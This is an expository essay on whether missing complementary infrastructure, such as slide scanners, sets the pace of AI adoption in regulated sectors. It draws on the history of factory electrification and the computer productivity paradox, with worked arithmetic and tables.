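# Complementary infrastructure and the speed of AI diffusion through regulated sectors

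## What complementary infrastructure is and how to test whether it sets the pace

Complementary infrastructure is the equipment, digital systems, data links and technical standards that a technology needs around it before it is useful. Pathologists, for example, diagnose most cancers by looking at a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide under a microscope. Software can now pick out tumours in images of tissue, but a laboratory that keeps its slides on glass has no images to feed into it, however good the software becomes. The laboratory first needs whole-slide imaging, which means a scanner that turns each slide into a high-resolution picture, storage for very large files and a program for viewing them. In a survey of 378 practice leaders, reported in the College of American Pathologists' bulletin *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026), 74 per cent said their practices do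 not scan slides.

Some economists and AI researchers think the pace of change in hospitals, banks and transport systems depends mostly on missing complementary infrastructure, not on the ability of the models. Others attribute the delay to regulators and insurers, or expect it to shrink once models are good enough. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and could be buying scanners, rewriting the fee schedule or training a better model.

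### Capability, products and diffusion

Capability is what a model can do when it has the inputs it needs. A product packages a capability as something an organisation can buy and use. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into routine use across the organisations that could use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The time between stages varies a lot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

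Economists call electricity, computing and a few other inventions general-purpose technologies because most of the economy can use them and they keep improving. Firms that use them also have to invent new processes and job designs. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review research on this "co-invention" and report that organisations that can do it cheaply tend to adopt first.

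The benefit should eventually appear in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, describes it as a residual, the growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital. A laboratory raises its TFP if it rearranges the work so that the same people and machines get through more cases, but not if it doubles its staff and scanners to read twice as many slides. Firms pay for much of this rearrangement before it yields anything, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

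### Infrastructure and institutional conditions

Approval, payment, liability rules, incentives and the organisation of work are institutional conditions rather than infrastructure, and they need a separate account. As a rough test, something is infrastructure if an organisation could buy or build it and it would keep working if the law and the fee schedule changed overnight. A scanner passes this test, but a billing code does not. Standards can belong to either category. The file format for a scanned slide is infrastructure, while a rule requiring manufacturers to use that format is an institutional condition.

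The claim that complementary infrastructure sets the pace of AI diffusion can be tested only if "infrastructure" excludes some of the other things that affect adoption. If it covers everything except the model, including regulators' decisions, insurers' fees and doctors' habits, then any gap between what a model can do and how much people use it is an infrastructure gap by definition, and no hospital could be a counterexample. Forecasters sometimes come close to this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out a "slow diffusion" position in which approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure all delay adoption, however capable the models are. That may well be right, but a health ministry could not use it to decide where to spend its money.

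The binding constraint on AI use is the factor whose improvement would raise use the most while everything else stays the same. The term comes from development economics, where Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, criticised governments for working through long lists of reforms. In their model, each distortion in an economy has a multiplier, λ, equal to the direct gain in welfare from easing that distortion slightly, and governments should start where λ is largest. The largest distortion may not have the largest λ. For example, if a country's firms see nothing worth investing in, abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do little for growth.

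Showing that something is important, or even scarce, therefore does not establish that it is a binding constraint. Santos and Hani argue in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that whether a factor is binding always depends on how it compares with the other factors. They give the example of Ghana, where schooling expanded greatly after 1970 while income per head stagnated.

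Hausmann and colleagues also ask first which broad factor is holding growth back, and only then what causes it. Arguments about AI tend to treat these two questions as one. A laboratory may have no scanner, for example, because no insurer pays extra for a scanned slide. The immediate constraint is infrastructure but its cause is institutional, so subsidising scanners or changing the fee might each get results.

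### Readiness and uptake

A simple piece of arithmetic keeps equipment apart from everything else:

**share of sites using AI = readiness × uptake among ready sites**

Readiness is the share of sites that have the infrastructure the AI tool requires. Uptake is the share of those sites that use the tool in routine work.

If readiness is 0.26, as in the pathologists' survey, and uptake is 0.5, then 13 per cent of laboratories use the tool. A perfect model could raise that to 26 per cent at most, because only equipped laboratories can adopt it. Giving every laboratory a scanner while uptake stayed at 0.5 would raise it to 50 per cent. Each extra percentage point of readiness adds half a point of use, and each extra point of uptake adds about a quarter of a point, so infrastructure is the binding constraint in this example. If readiness were 0.95 and uptake 0.1, use would be 9.5 per cent, and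 equipping the remaining laboratories would add only half a point.

The 0.5 is an assumption based on a small set of interviews. CAP Today's *What 10 large U.S. labs say about their digital pathology journeys* (2025) describes interviews that Lisa-Jean Clifford, president of the software company Gestalt Diagnostics, held with ten of the largest American laboratories that had already gone digital, half of which had adopted AI. Ten very large laboratories are a poor guide to the rest, and true uptake among ready sites is probably lower.

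The 0.26 also overstates how many practices could use a tool that has to run at the moment of diagnosis. Only 57 per cent of the practices that scan slides use the scans for primary diagnosis, so at most 15 per cent of all practices could use such a tool. Counting sites doesn't show how much of each site's work has been digitised. Among the laboratories that gave Clifford figures, the three with the most cases had digitised less than a tenth of their work.

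Readiness also changes over time. A good enough model gives laboratories a reason to buy scanners, so the 26 per cent ceiling is firm over a year or two but much less so over ten. The laboratories that buy scanners last may be the least interested in AI, in which case uptake among laboratories with scanners falls as readiness rises.

### What the rival explanations predict

Uptake bundles together everything that is not infrastructure, including the quality of the model. Each candidate for the real brake should leave different traces.

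| If this sets the pace | One should see |
|---|---|
| Missing infrastructure | Use climbs soon after a site gets the equipment. Better models change little at sites without it. |
| A model that is not good or reliable enough | Ready sites are slow too, and speed up when error rates fall. Easy tasks go first. |
| Approval | Use jumps once a regulator clears the product. Equally equipped countries diverge if their regulators do. |
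| Payment | Use follows the fee schedule. Sites that cannot bill for the tool hold back, scanners or no scanners. |
| Liability | Sites let the tool advise or double-check but not decide. Use shifts after a court ruling or a change in insurance terms. |
| Weak incentives | Equally equipped sites differ according to who gains. A hospital that earns a fee per test is slow to adopt software that cuts testing. |

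If infrastructure sets the pace, ready sites should adopt AI much faster than unready sites with access to the same model. Part of that difference is mechanical, since a laboratory without scanned images cannot run image software. Ready sites alone provide more informative evidence. If they adopt quickly once the equipment is in place, infrastructure was what slowed them. If they stay slow for years, something else is holding them back, and installing scanners at more sites would not make those sites adopt quickly.

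Firms already have the equipment for some uses of AI. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, most of them economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, found little capital deepening (growth in equipment and other capital per worker) at the typical firm that adopts AI. These firms mostly rent AI. An office with computers and an internet connection can use a chatbot the day it signs up, so hardware is unlikely to limit the benefit there.

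### Why ready and unready sites are hard to compare

Well-equipped sites are also richer and larger. Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025), in *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals*, found that AI adoption was more common in large hospitals and in metropolitan areas. A large urban hospital has better scanners than a rural one, but also more specialists, more cash and a larger legal department. Comparing adoption rates without adjusting for these other differences would attribute their effects to the scanners.

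Newer evidence on companies has the same problem. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares firms' adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 with their 2021 stocks of organisational capital, research and software. Firms with larger stocks were more likely to adopt. Because the stocks predate adoption, the chatbot cannot have caused the investment. The pattern fits the view that AI depends on complements, but it would look much the same if well-managed firms both built up larger stocks and adopted promising technology early.

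The bias can also run the other way, because the sites with the worst equipment may have the most to gain. Agrawal and colleagues make this point with data on 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Advanced internal systems, which take expertise to install, were more common in big cities. Email and web browsing were somewhat more common in small towns and rural areas, where cheap communication with the outside world was more valuable. A remote clinic with no specialist on site might want diagnostic software more than a teaching hospital does, and comparing the two would then understate how much the missing equipment matters.

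Following the same site before and after it installs the equipment avoids some of the bias that comes from comparing different sites. But if a hospital buys scanners because it already plans to use AI, the scanners' effect on adoption will look larger than it is. The best tests come from sites that get their equipment for reasons unrelated to AI, or from a new model that reaches ready and unready sites at the same time.

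### Drop-in tools and system-wide change

Two tools that need the same equipment can spread at different speeds if one fits the existing work and the other requires people to redesign it. The book *Power and Prediction*, reviewed in QRCA Views, calls a tool a "point solution" if it improves one procedure without changing the others, and a "system solution" if it works only when the procedures that depend on it change too.

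*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) uses a small model to show the difference between modular and tightly coupled businesses. A retailer decides what to recommend to a customer and what to keep in stock. In a modular business, each decision pays off separately. A recommendation that suits the customer earns α, and stock that matches the recommendation earns γ. In a tightly coupled business, neither earns anything alone, but getting both right earns β, which is larger than α + γ. The number *m* runs from 0 for a tightly coupled business to 1 for a modular one.

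Without AI, the retailer recommends its best-seller to everyone. The best-seller suits the customer with probability ρ, and the stock manager always knows what to order. The expected return is

*m*(ρα + γ) + (1 − *m*)ρβ.

Now add an AI that predicts every customer's taste perfectly. The recommendation is always right, but the stock manager does not see it and goes on ordering the best-seller, which matches only with probability ρ. The return becomes

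*m*(α + ργ) + (1 − *m*)ρβ.

The gain from AI is the difference, *m*(1 − ρ)(α − γ). A tightly coupled business, with *m* = 0, gains nothing even though the predictions are perfect. A modular business gains as long as α exceeds γ.

Next, suppose the software messages the stock manager whenever it recommends something other than the best-seller, at a cost of *c* per message. The gain over having no AI is now (1 − ρ)[*m*α + (1 − *m*)β − *c*], which is largest when *m* = 0. With made-up values of α = 4, γ = 2, β = 10, ρ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the modular retailer gains 1 from AI alone and 1.5 from AI with messages, while the tightly coupled retailer gains 0 and 4.5.

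The tool that fits existing work therefore spreads first, in the organisations that need to change least, and the larger gains come only after reorganisation. The model is very simple, with only two decisions, perfect predictions and nobody who objects. Even so, the messages involve both kinds of complement, since the data link that carries them is infrastructure and the stock manager's willingness to act on them is organisation of work.

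Telephone switching shows how long the reorganisation can take. Inventors had automatic switchboards in the 1880s, but call switching was tied to nearly every other activity at AT&T, so replacing the operators meant changing those activities too. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* describes this history, drawing on research by Feigenbaum and Gross. More recent work on AI also suggests that interdependence between tasks matters. The researcher Shahidi told MIT Sloan that one step AI does badly can undermine a whole chain of tasks, and that firms may do better to give AI an entire chain, including steps that people do better, because every handover between software and person requires coordination.

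*Similarities and Differences* gives a medical example of how disagreement within a hospital can block an AI tool. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used records of 246,265 emergency visits to build an AI that predicts heart attacks better than the doctors did. Doctors can order a stress test, at about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, an invasive procedure at about $28,000 that both confirms a blockage and allows treatment. Agrawal and colleagues assigned rough payoffs to each choice. For a patient with a 15 per cent risk, doctors and administrators both prefer to start with the stress test, and at 99 per cent both prefer to skip it. At 50 per cent, the doctors' payoff is higher with the stress test first ($125,450 against $122,000), but the administrators' is higher with immediate catheterisation ($9,250 against about $8,560). A better model that moves many patients from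 15 per cent to 50 per cent therefore creates a dispute, and the administration may decline the model to avoid it. The hospital in this example has the records, the tests and the software, but no agreement about whose payoff counts.

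## Electric motors in American factories, 1880 to 1930

Between 1880 and 1930, American manufacturers switched from steam engines and water wheels to electric motors to power their machines. Factories probably began running machinery with electric motors in 1883. In 1899, motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity that drove factory machinery, and manufacturing productivity did not take off until the 1920s. Economists who study general-purpose technologies have used this delay as a model for delays with other technologies, including the computer. They mostly blamed it on old factories and the time needed to learn how to design new ones. Since 2020, researchers with data on individual counties and mills have found that productivity rose soon after cheap electricity arrived.

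### How steam drove a factory

A steam-driven factory usually had one large central engine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the engineering journals of the period to describe how power got from the engine to the machines. A belt from the engine turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts from the line shaft turned shorter parallel rods called countershafts, and another belt ran from each countershaft down to a machine. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that slid the belt from an idle pulley to a drive pulley. Other belts carried power to the upper floors through holes in the ceiling.

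The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant moving the work back and forth across the building. All the shafting turned from morning until night, however few machines were running, and friction used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft or the engine broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Workers filled thousands of oil drippers and tightened the belts as they stretched. Fire could spread through the belt holes, so some owners built expensive enclosed towers for the belts.

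### Electric line shaft drive and group drive

The first electric factories replaced only the engine and kept all the shafts and belts, an arrangement engineers called electric line shaft drive. Most early motors had less than one horsepower, but in 1885 Frank Sprague introduced reliable motors of up to 15 horsepower, and 250 were in use in American cities by the end of 1886. Much larger motors followed. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors stood in the basement beside the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The current came by overhead wire from a dam upriver.

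Line shaft drive required almost nothing but a supply of current, and it saved money mainly for small users. According to engineers' figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned seven to ten pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower burned as little as a pound and a half. A small workshop could therefore save money by buying power from a central station, a plant that generated electricity for many customers. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell estimated that five horsepower of current cost no more than the wages of the man who tended the engine. A large factory did better to keep its steam engine unless it could get power from a distant waterfall.

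In the 1890s engineers also began to use wires to carry power inside the building. Under group drive, each motor turned a short line shaft that served one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. A factory could stop one shop and leave the rest running, and a broken shaft affected only its own group of machines.

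Group drive needed much more electricity, and in the 1890s and 1900s most manufacturers generated it themselves. As late as 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on current from the factory's own generators. The system also worked best in a building designed for it. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with its shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, where belts from a central shaft could hardly have reached them.

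Group drive typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal than steam. Devine found that fuel for generating power was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so this saving would have cut total costs by less than one per cent. Owners gained more from grouping related machines in one shop, and some paid lower fire insurance premiums because their buildings no longer had holes for belts.

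### A motor on every machine

Unit drive did away with the shafts and gave each machine its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines, because it needed so much motor capacity. Machines in a group rarely need full power at the same time, so a shared motor can be smaller than their combined peak load would require. A machine with its own motor needs one big enough for its heaviest work. The motors for unit drive often had a total capacity five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same machines.

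Unit drive also needed machines that could take a motor, but toolmakers had always built lathes and presses with pulleys for belts. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan said progress would depend on a complete redesign of the tools, yet a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Utilities increasingly supplied alternating current after 1895, and the motors that used it were cheap and simple but ran well at only one speed. This limit mattered less once factories bought specialised machines that did the same job all day.

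The United States Government Printing Office measured the energy saved by giving each press its own motor. With all 13 presses running, group drive used 0.553 watt-hours per impression and separate motors used 0.485. With only five running, group drive used more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression because its shafts still had to turn, while separate motors still used 0.485.

Manufacturers cared more about output than about saving power. With electric drive, they could put machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, travelling cranes could lift heavy pieces anywhere in the building, and daylight could come in through the roof. The Printing Office found room for 40 more presses without adding floor area. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and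 belts.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent under electric drive, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Manufacturers had volunteered these reports at engineering meetings, so firms that gained little are probably missing. Even so, a 20 per cent rise in output was worth far more than any saving on coal could have been, and it came from rearranging the factory.

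### Why it took until the 1920s

The horsepower figures in Devine's longer study show how slowly motors spread at first, and where their power came from.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive capacity | Share of motor capacity running on purchased current | Steam engines driving machines directly, million horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 8.0 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 12.0 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 11.5 |
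| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 6.9 |

For twenty years motors accounted for most of the growth in capacity without replacing much steam power. Steam engines drove more machinery directly in 1909 than in 1899, and nearly as much in 1919. Manufacturers did not retire them in large numbers until the 1920s.

The first column somewhat overstates how much work had switched to electricity by 1929, because unit drive needs much more motor capacity than group drive. A factory might run half its machines from a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other half from 100 horsepower of group motors. If it then gives each machine in the second half its own motor, at five times the total capacity, the electric share of capacity rises from 50 to 83 per cent, although no more machines run on electricity than before.

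Factories were slow to electrify partly because electricity was expensive. Direct current was expensive to send over long distances, and alternating current became common only after 1895. Steam turbines, which made large power stations much cheaper to run than small ones, became the main type of generating engine in utilities around 1917. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the real momentum of factory electrification to after 1914–17, when utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. Prices fell partly because regulation of utilities had largely moved from town governments to the states, which made regional networks easier to finance. Power stations and transmission lines are infrastructure by the previous section's test, but this institutional change helped to get them built.

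David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow adoption of electric motors before the 1920s largely to existing steam factories still being usable. The owner of an old steam factory has already paid for the building and shafts, so he compares only its running costs with the full cost of a new factory. Suppose a batch of goods costs $100 to make in the old factory and $110 in a new electric one, of which $80 is running costs and $30 goes towards the building and machines. The owner keeps using steam because it is $10 cheaper. A newcomer has to pay for a building and machines either way, so if a new steam factory would cost $125 a batch, including $25 for the building and machines, the newcomer chooses electricity. Motors therefore go first into new firms and growing industries. Established firms follow when their buildings wear out or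 when investment becomes attractive, as it did in the 1920s.

Devine's account of the power companies fits this reasoning. The companies had less success with manufacturers who already generated their own electricity than with those building new plants. Some of the growth in demand came from small firms that had previously rented power from a landlord's shaft along with their floor space.

David's other explanation was learning. He had compared electricity with computers in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), and in his better-known 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he argued that people understood the advantages of the new layouts in principle long before they could build them everywhere. Architects and electrical engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and a few more of them gained experience with each new plant. In *Understanding Digital Technology's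 Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David adds that workforce skills, forms of organisation and regulations also have to change, and says that these changes usually take decades.

There is some direct evidence that factory owners needed help. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free. Engineers were arguing over whether group or unit drive was better in 1895, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it was hard to say without knowing all the operating conditions.

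Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. It rose 76 per cent over that decade, compared with 22 per cent in the private domestic economy as a whole. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which points to a cause that most of them shared. Capital per unit of output rose in every industry group between 1899 and 1909 but fell in 15 of 17 during the 1920s. It tended to fall more where electrification had gone further, as one would expect if factories no longer needed heavy shafts or the strong buildings that held them up, and if materials moved through the factories faster.

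The labour market also changed in the 1920s. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 cut off mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and fewer workers changed jobs. David and Wright think that the surge in productivity came from electrification and these labour market changes together, and that each made the other more valuable. Estimates of electrification's share of productivity growth in 1919–29 range from a quarter to a half.

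### Evidence from counties and cotton mills

National figures cannot separate the effects of electricity from those of other changes in the same years. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) looks for places and industries where electricity was more valuable early on. Factories near early hydroelectric plants had better access because power did not travel far at first, and industries that already used a lot of power before electrification had more to gain. The paper combines these two differences, using manufacturing censuses from 1890 to 1940 for large urban counties.

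Their method compares gaps between industries. Suppose that in counties near a hydroelectric plant, output per worker rises by 30 per cent in industries that use a lot of power and by 15 per cent in those that use little, a gap of 15 points. Elsewhere the figures are 20 and 15 per cent, a gap of 5. The method attributes the difference between the gaps, 10 points, to electricity. A good harbour would not distort the result if it helped every industry in a county equally, and neither would an invention that helped one industry equally across the country. (The numbers are made up, but the real estimate is about the same size.)

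By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had raised productivity growth by about 10 per cent in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use compared with one at the 25th. The effect was visible by 1900 and lasted. Within ten years the affected industries were also using more capital, employing a larger share of low-skilled workers and a smaller share of craftsmen, and dividing the work into a wider range of occupations. David expected these kinds of reorganisation to take much longer.

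An effect by 1900 is plausible even though motors were then only about 5 per cent of national capacity. According to Devine, 85 per cent of manufacturers' own generating capacity in 1899 was hydroelectric, so the few factories with electric drive were concentrated in areas with hydropower, where this method can detect an effect.

The evidence that the effect was fast has limits. The main censuses came every ten years, so they would not show a five-year lag. Fiszbein and colleagues also measure value added per worker, which rises when a firm buys more machinery, whereas total factor productivity counts the machinery as an input. They accept that much of the effect may be due to cheaper power. Cheaper power alone could not have had much effect on a typical factory, where fuel was at most 3 per cent of costs, but the industries that matter most in their estimate used far more power, so cheaper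 power is a more plausible explanation for them.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used records of individual factories, which are rare for this period because the census manuscripts no longer exist. The records came from the North Carolina labour department's yearly reports on manufacturers from 1905 to 1926, which allowed him to follow 714 cotton mills over time. Between those years, the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 per cent.

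Because Damron could compare the same mill before and after it electrified, permanent differences between mills, such as a better location, do not bias his estimate. He found that mills that electrified increased output and productivity relative to those that did not. They also used more capital and energy, but this explained little of the rise in output per worker. The mills did not move to better products or run more night shifts, so he could rule out those explanations. Average wages rose, most of all for the best-paid workers, while labour's share of the value of output fell. Owners may have electrified when they expected a few good years, which would make the gains from electrification look larger than they were.

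Some mills waited to electrify despite the large gains. Damron found that mills with steam engines were more likely to electrify than mills with water wheels. A mill that already owned a dam and a wheel got its power at little extra cost, so this finding supports David's argument about old plant at the level of individual mills. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or single owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made electrification more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres.

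### Did other countries get the same boost?

In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou used data on electricity use per worker in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War to test statistically for a lasting upward shift in productivity as electricity spread. They found no general boost, and the strong American relationship did not carry over to the other countries. They also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935 and found a link between electricity use and output per worker that was moderate at best.

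For most of the period, an American factory worker used about three times as much electricity as a European one. In the early 1920s the other four countries used about as much per worker as the United States had around 1907, and by the mid-1930s about as much as it had in 1920. American productivity took off after 1919, so the data for the other countries may stop just where the gains would have started. The British comparison also covers only five years during the Depression, when owners had little time or money to rebuild their factories.

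This defence of the older view has a weakness, since one can always say that a country without a surge had not yet used enough electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou object that the theory pays too much attention to how widely a technology spreads, and too little to how much each user gains and how fast. Their results also fit what David and Wright say about wages. The American surge coincided with a change in the labour market that had American causes, and there is no reason to expect the same surge in countries without that change.

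Cheaper electricity accounts for some of the American lead. British manufacturers paid about 1.65 American cents per kilowatt-hour in 1935. American manufacturers paid 1.27 cents in 1929 and 1.02 cents in 1937. Ristuccia and Solomou attribute the difference to America's cheap coal and oil.

### Slow spread and fast gains

National productivity can rise slowly even when each factory gains quickly, because factories electrify at different times. Suppose every factory's output per worker rises by 20 per cent as soon as it electrifies, and that motors' share of drive capacity roughly matches the share of factories that have electrified. Electricity would then have raised national output per worker by 1 per cent in 1899, 5 per cent in 1909, 11 per cent in 1919 and 16 per cent in 1929. Similarly, Fiszbein and colleagues found the long delay in productivity gains when they compared industries without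 regard to location, but it disappeared once they accounted for which counties had access to hydropower.

The same arithmetic cannot account for the productivity surge of the 1920s, though. It adds between 4 and 6 percentage points in each decade, but in the figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour worked in manufacturing rose by 14 per cent from 1899 to 1909, 12 per cent in the next decade and 72 per cent from 1919 to 1929. Factories probably gained much more from electricity in the 1920s than before, because unit drive in new buildings allowed a bigger reorganisation than group drive in old ones. Most of the surge probably still came from other changes. The labour market was changing, and Henry Ford's assembly methods were spreading to other firms.

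Before about 1914, the supply of cheap electricity seems to have been the binding constraint on adoption. Factories near hydroelectric plants adopted motors early and gained from them within a decade, while similar factories elsewhere did not. Better motors would have done little for a mill 100 kilometres from the nearest dam. The newer studies make slow learning a weaker explanation for the delay in these years, since firms with access to power reorganised their work fairly soon.

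Once utilities could deliver cheap power, factories built for steam became the bigger obstacle. This needed a different remedy, because a power company could extend its lines but could not make an owner tear down a building that still earned money. The shafts and belts in these factories were also complementary infrastructure, but for an older technology. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shaft until 1962.

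## Computers and the delayed rise in productivity, 1970 to 2005

American businesses bought more and more computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but national productivity grew much more slowly than it had before. Growth picked up around 1995 and slowed again after about 2005. Economists have better evidence on this delay than on the delay with electric motors, because they have yearly figures for hundreds of large firms.

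### Solow's remark

The MIT economist Robert Solow made the best-known comment on the problem in a 1987 book review, *We'd Better Watch Out*. The book's authors, Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, thought American industry had failed to exploit a revolution in programmable automation. Solow pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere during this revolution, even in Japan, and wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

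Triplett (1998) reports in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that American output per hour worked grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1 per cent a year afterwards. Output per hour doubles in 24 years at the earlier rate and in 63 years at the later one. Growth in TFP, which American statisticians call multifactor productivity, fell from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent a year.

In the late 1990s, some economists proposed a single answer to two questions: why productivity growth slowed after 1973, and why computers did not speed it up again. They argued that information technology (IT) had itself caused the slowdown because firms took so long to learn to use it. Oliner and Sichel (2000) call this view controversial in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. One critic doubted that the costs of learning were large enough, and another showed that the result depends heavily on assumptions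 about how firms learn.

### Why computers added so little before 1995

Oliner and Sichel thought the second puzzle came from unrealistic expectations, because businesses did not yet own enough computers to make much difference. They used growth accounting, which Solow had pioneered in 1957. This method estimates an input's contribution to growth by multiplying the input's growth by its share of income. In the first half of the 1990s, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year but earned only about 1.4 per cent of business income, so it contributed about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth (0.014 × 17). Software and communication equipment together contributed about the same amount.

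Nobody observes the income share directly, so Oliner and Sichel calculated it by assuming that every kind of capital earns the same net return, which was about 4 per cent in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30 per cent of its value to depreciation that year and another 34 per cent to falling computer prices, so it had to earn 68 per cent of its value to match the net return on other capital. The assumption may be wrong, and some researchers found higher returns. But according to Triplett, even generous assumptions about returns raised the contribution of hardware only to 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points a year.

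### The revival after 1995

After 1995 businesses bought far more computers. By 1999 their yearly investment in computer equipment, adjusted for price and quality, had more than quadrupled. Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6 per cent a year in 1991–95 to nearly 2.7 per cent in 1996–99. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2001) reproduced Oliner and Sichel's estimate of where the increase came from:

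| Source of the increase | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Businesses using more IT | 0.45 |
| More efficient production of computers and chips | 0.37 |
| More efficient production of everything else | 0.30 |
| Other | −0.10 |
| Total (parts do not add exactly because of rounding) | 1.04 |

Oliner and Sichel's main estimate is that IT explains about two-thirds of the productivity revival, or nearly four-fifths if chips used in products other than computers are included. They inferred chip makers' efficiency from prices. If chip prices fall quickly while the makers' input costs stay much the same, the makers must be getting more chips from the same inputs, or they would go out of business.

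Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh used a similar method but estimated a smaller contribution from the use of computer hardware, 0.36 points a year in 1996–98 against Oliner and Sichel's 0.6 in 1996–99. Most of the gap comes from definitions. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the value of living in one's own house as output, which makes business computers a smaller share of the total. They also assumed that a computer becomes productive only a year after a firm installs it, so their figures lag in a boom. They still found that the contribution was about double that of 1974–95.

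### The fading after 2005

Businesses cut their IT investment sharply after 2000, when the technology boom collapsed. Many analysts expected productivity growth to slow, but it rose further for several years. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) found in *Explaining a Productive Decade* that the use and production of IT both contributed less to this growth than before. The extra growth came mainly from higher total factor productivity in the rest of the economy.

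Oliner and colleagues found more support for cost cutting than for delayed benefits from 1990s IT spending as an explanation for the productivity gains of the early 2000s. The industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest gains. Industries' IT capital was linked to changes in their productivity growth in the 1990s, but not after 2000. Oliner and colleagues did not expect the gains to continue, because a firm can cut the same costs only once.

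They still expected output per hour to grow by about 2.25 per cent a year, with a range of 1.25 to 3.25. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected around 2.5 per cent a year for the next decade. In a 2017 article on mismeasurement, Chad Syverson calculated that the actual US rate was 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, down from 2.8 per cent from 1995 to 2004. Growth also slowed in other countries. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, slides for a workshop in Australia, Syverson (2022) reported that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent a year.

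### Which firms gained from computers

National productivity figures average together firms that benefited from computers and firms that wasted their money on them. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994, relating the growth of each firm's computer stock to the growth of its output and productivity.

Over one year, computers added about as much to firms' output as their cost would lead one to expect, but over five to seven years they added up to five times as much. For example, if computers make up 1 per cent of a firm's costs and the firm increases its stock of them by 20 per cent, one would expect output to rise by 0.2 per cent. The rise would be roughly that over one year, and as much as 1 per cent over five to seven years.

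Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were also making slower investments, such as retraining staff and redesigning jobs, and that the larger return over seven years came from computers and these investments together. Errors in the data could explain part of the pattern, since they obscure a one-year change more than a seven-year change. Firms that were growing for other reasons may also have bought more computers.

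*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, tested the explanation more directly. In 1995 and 1996, they asked managers at several hundred large American firms how skilled their employees were and how they organised work, including whether employees worked in self-managing teams and who decided the pace and method of work. They then matched the answers to records of the firms' computers and finances. Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralised work and more skilled staff, and computers were associated with larger gains in output where firms combined them with decentralised work and skilled staff.

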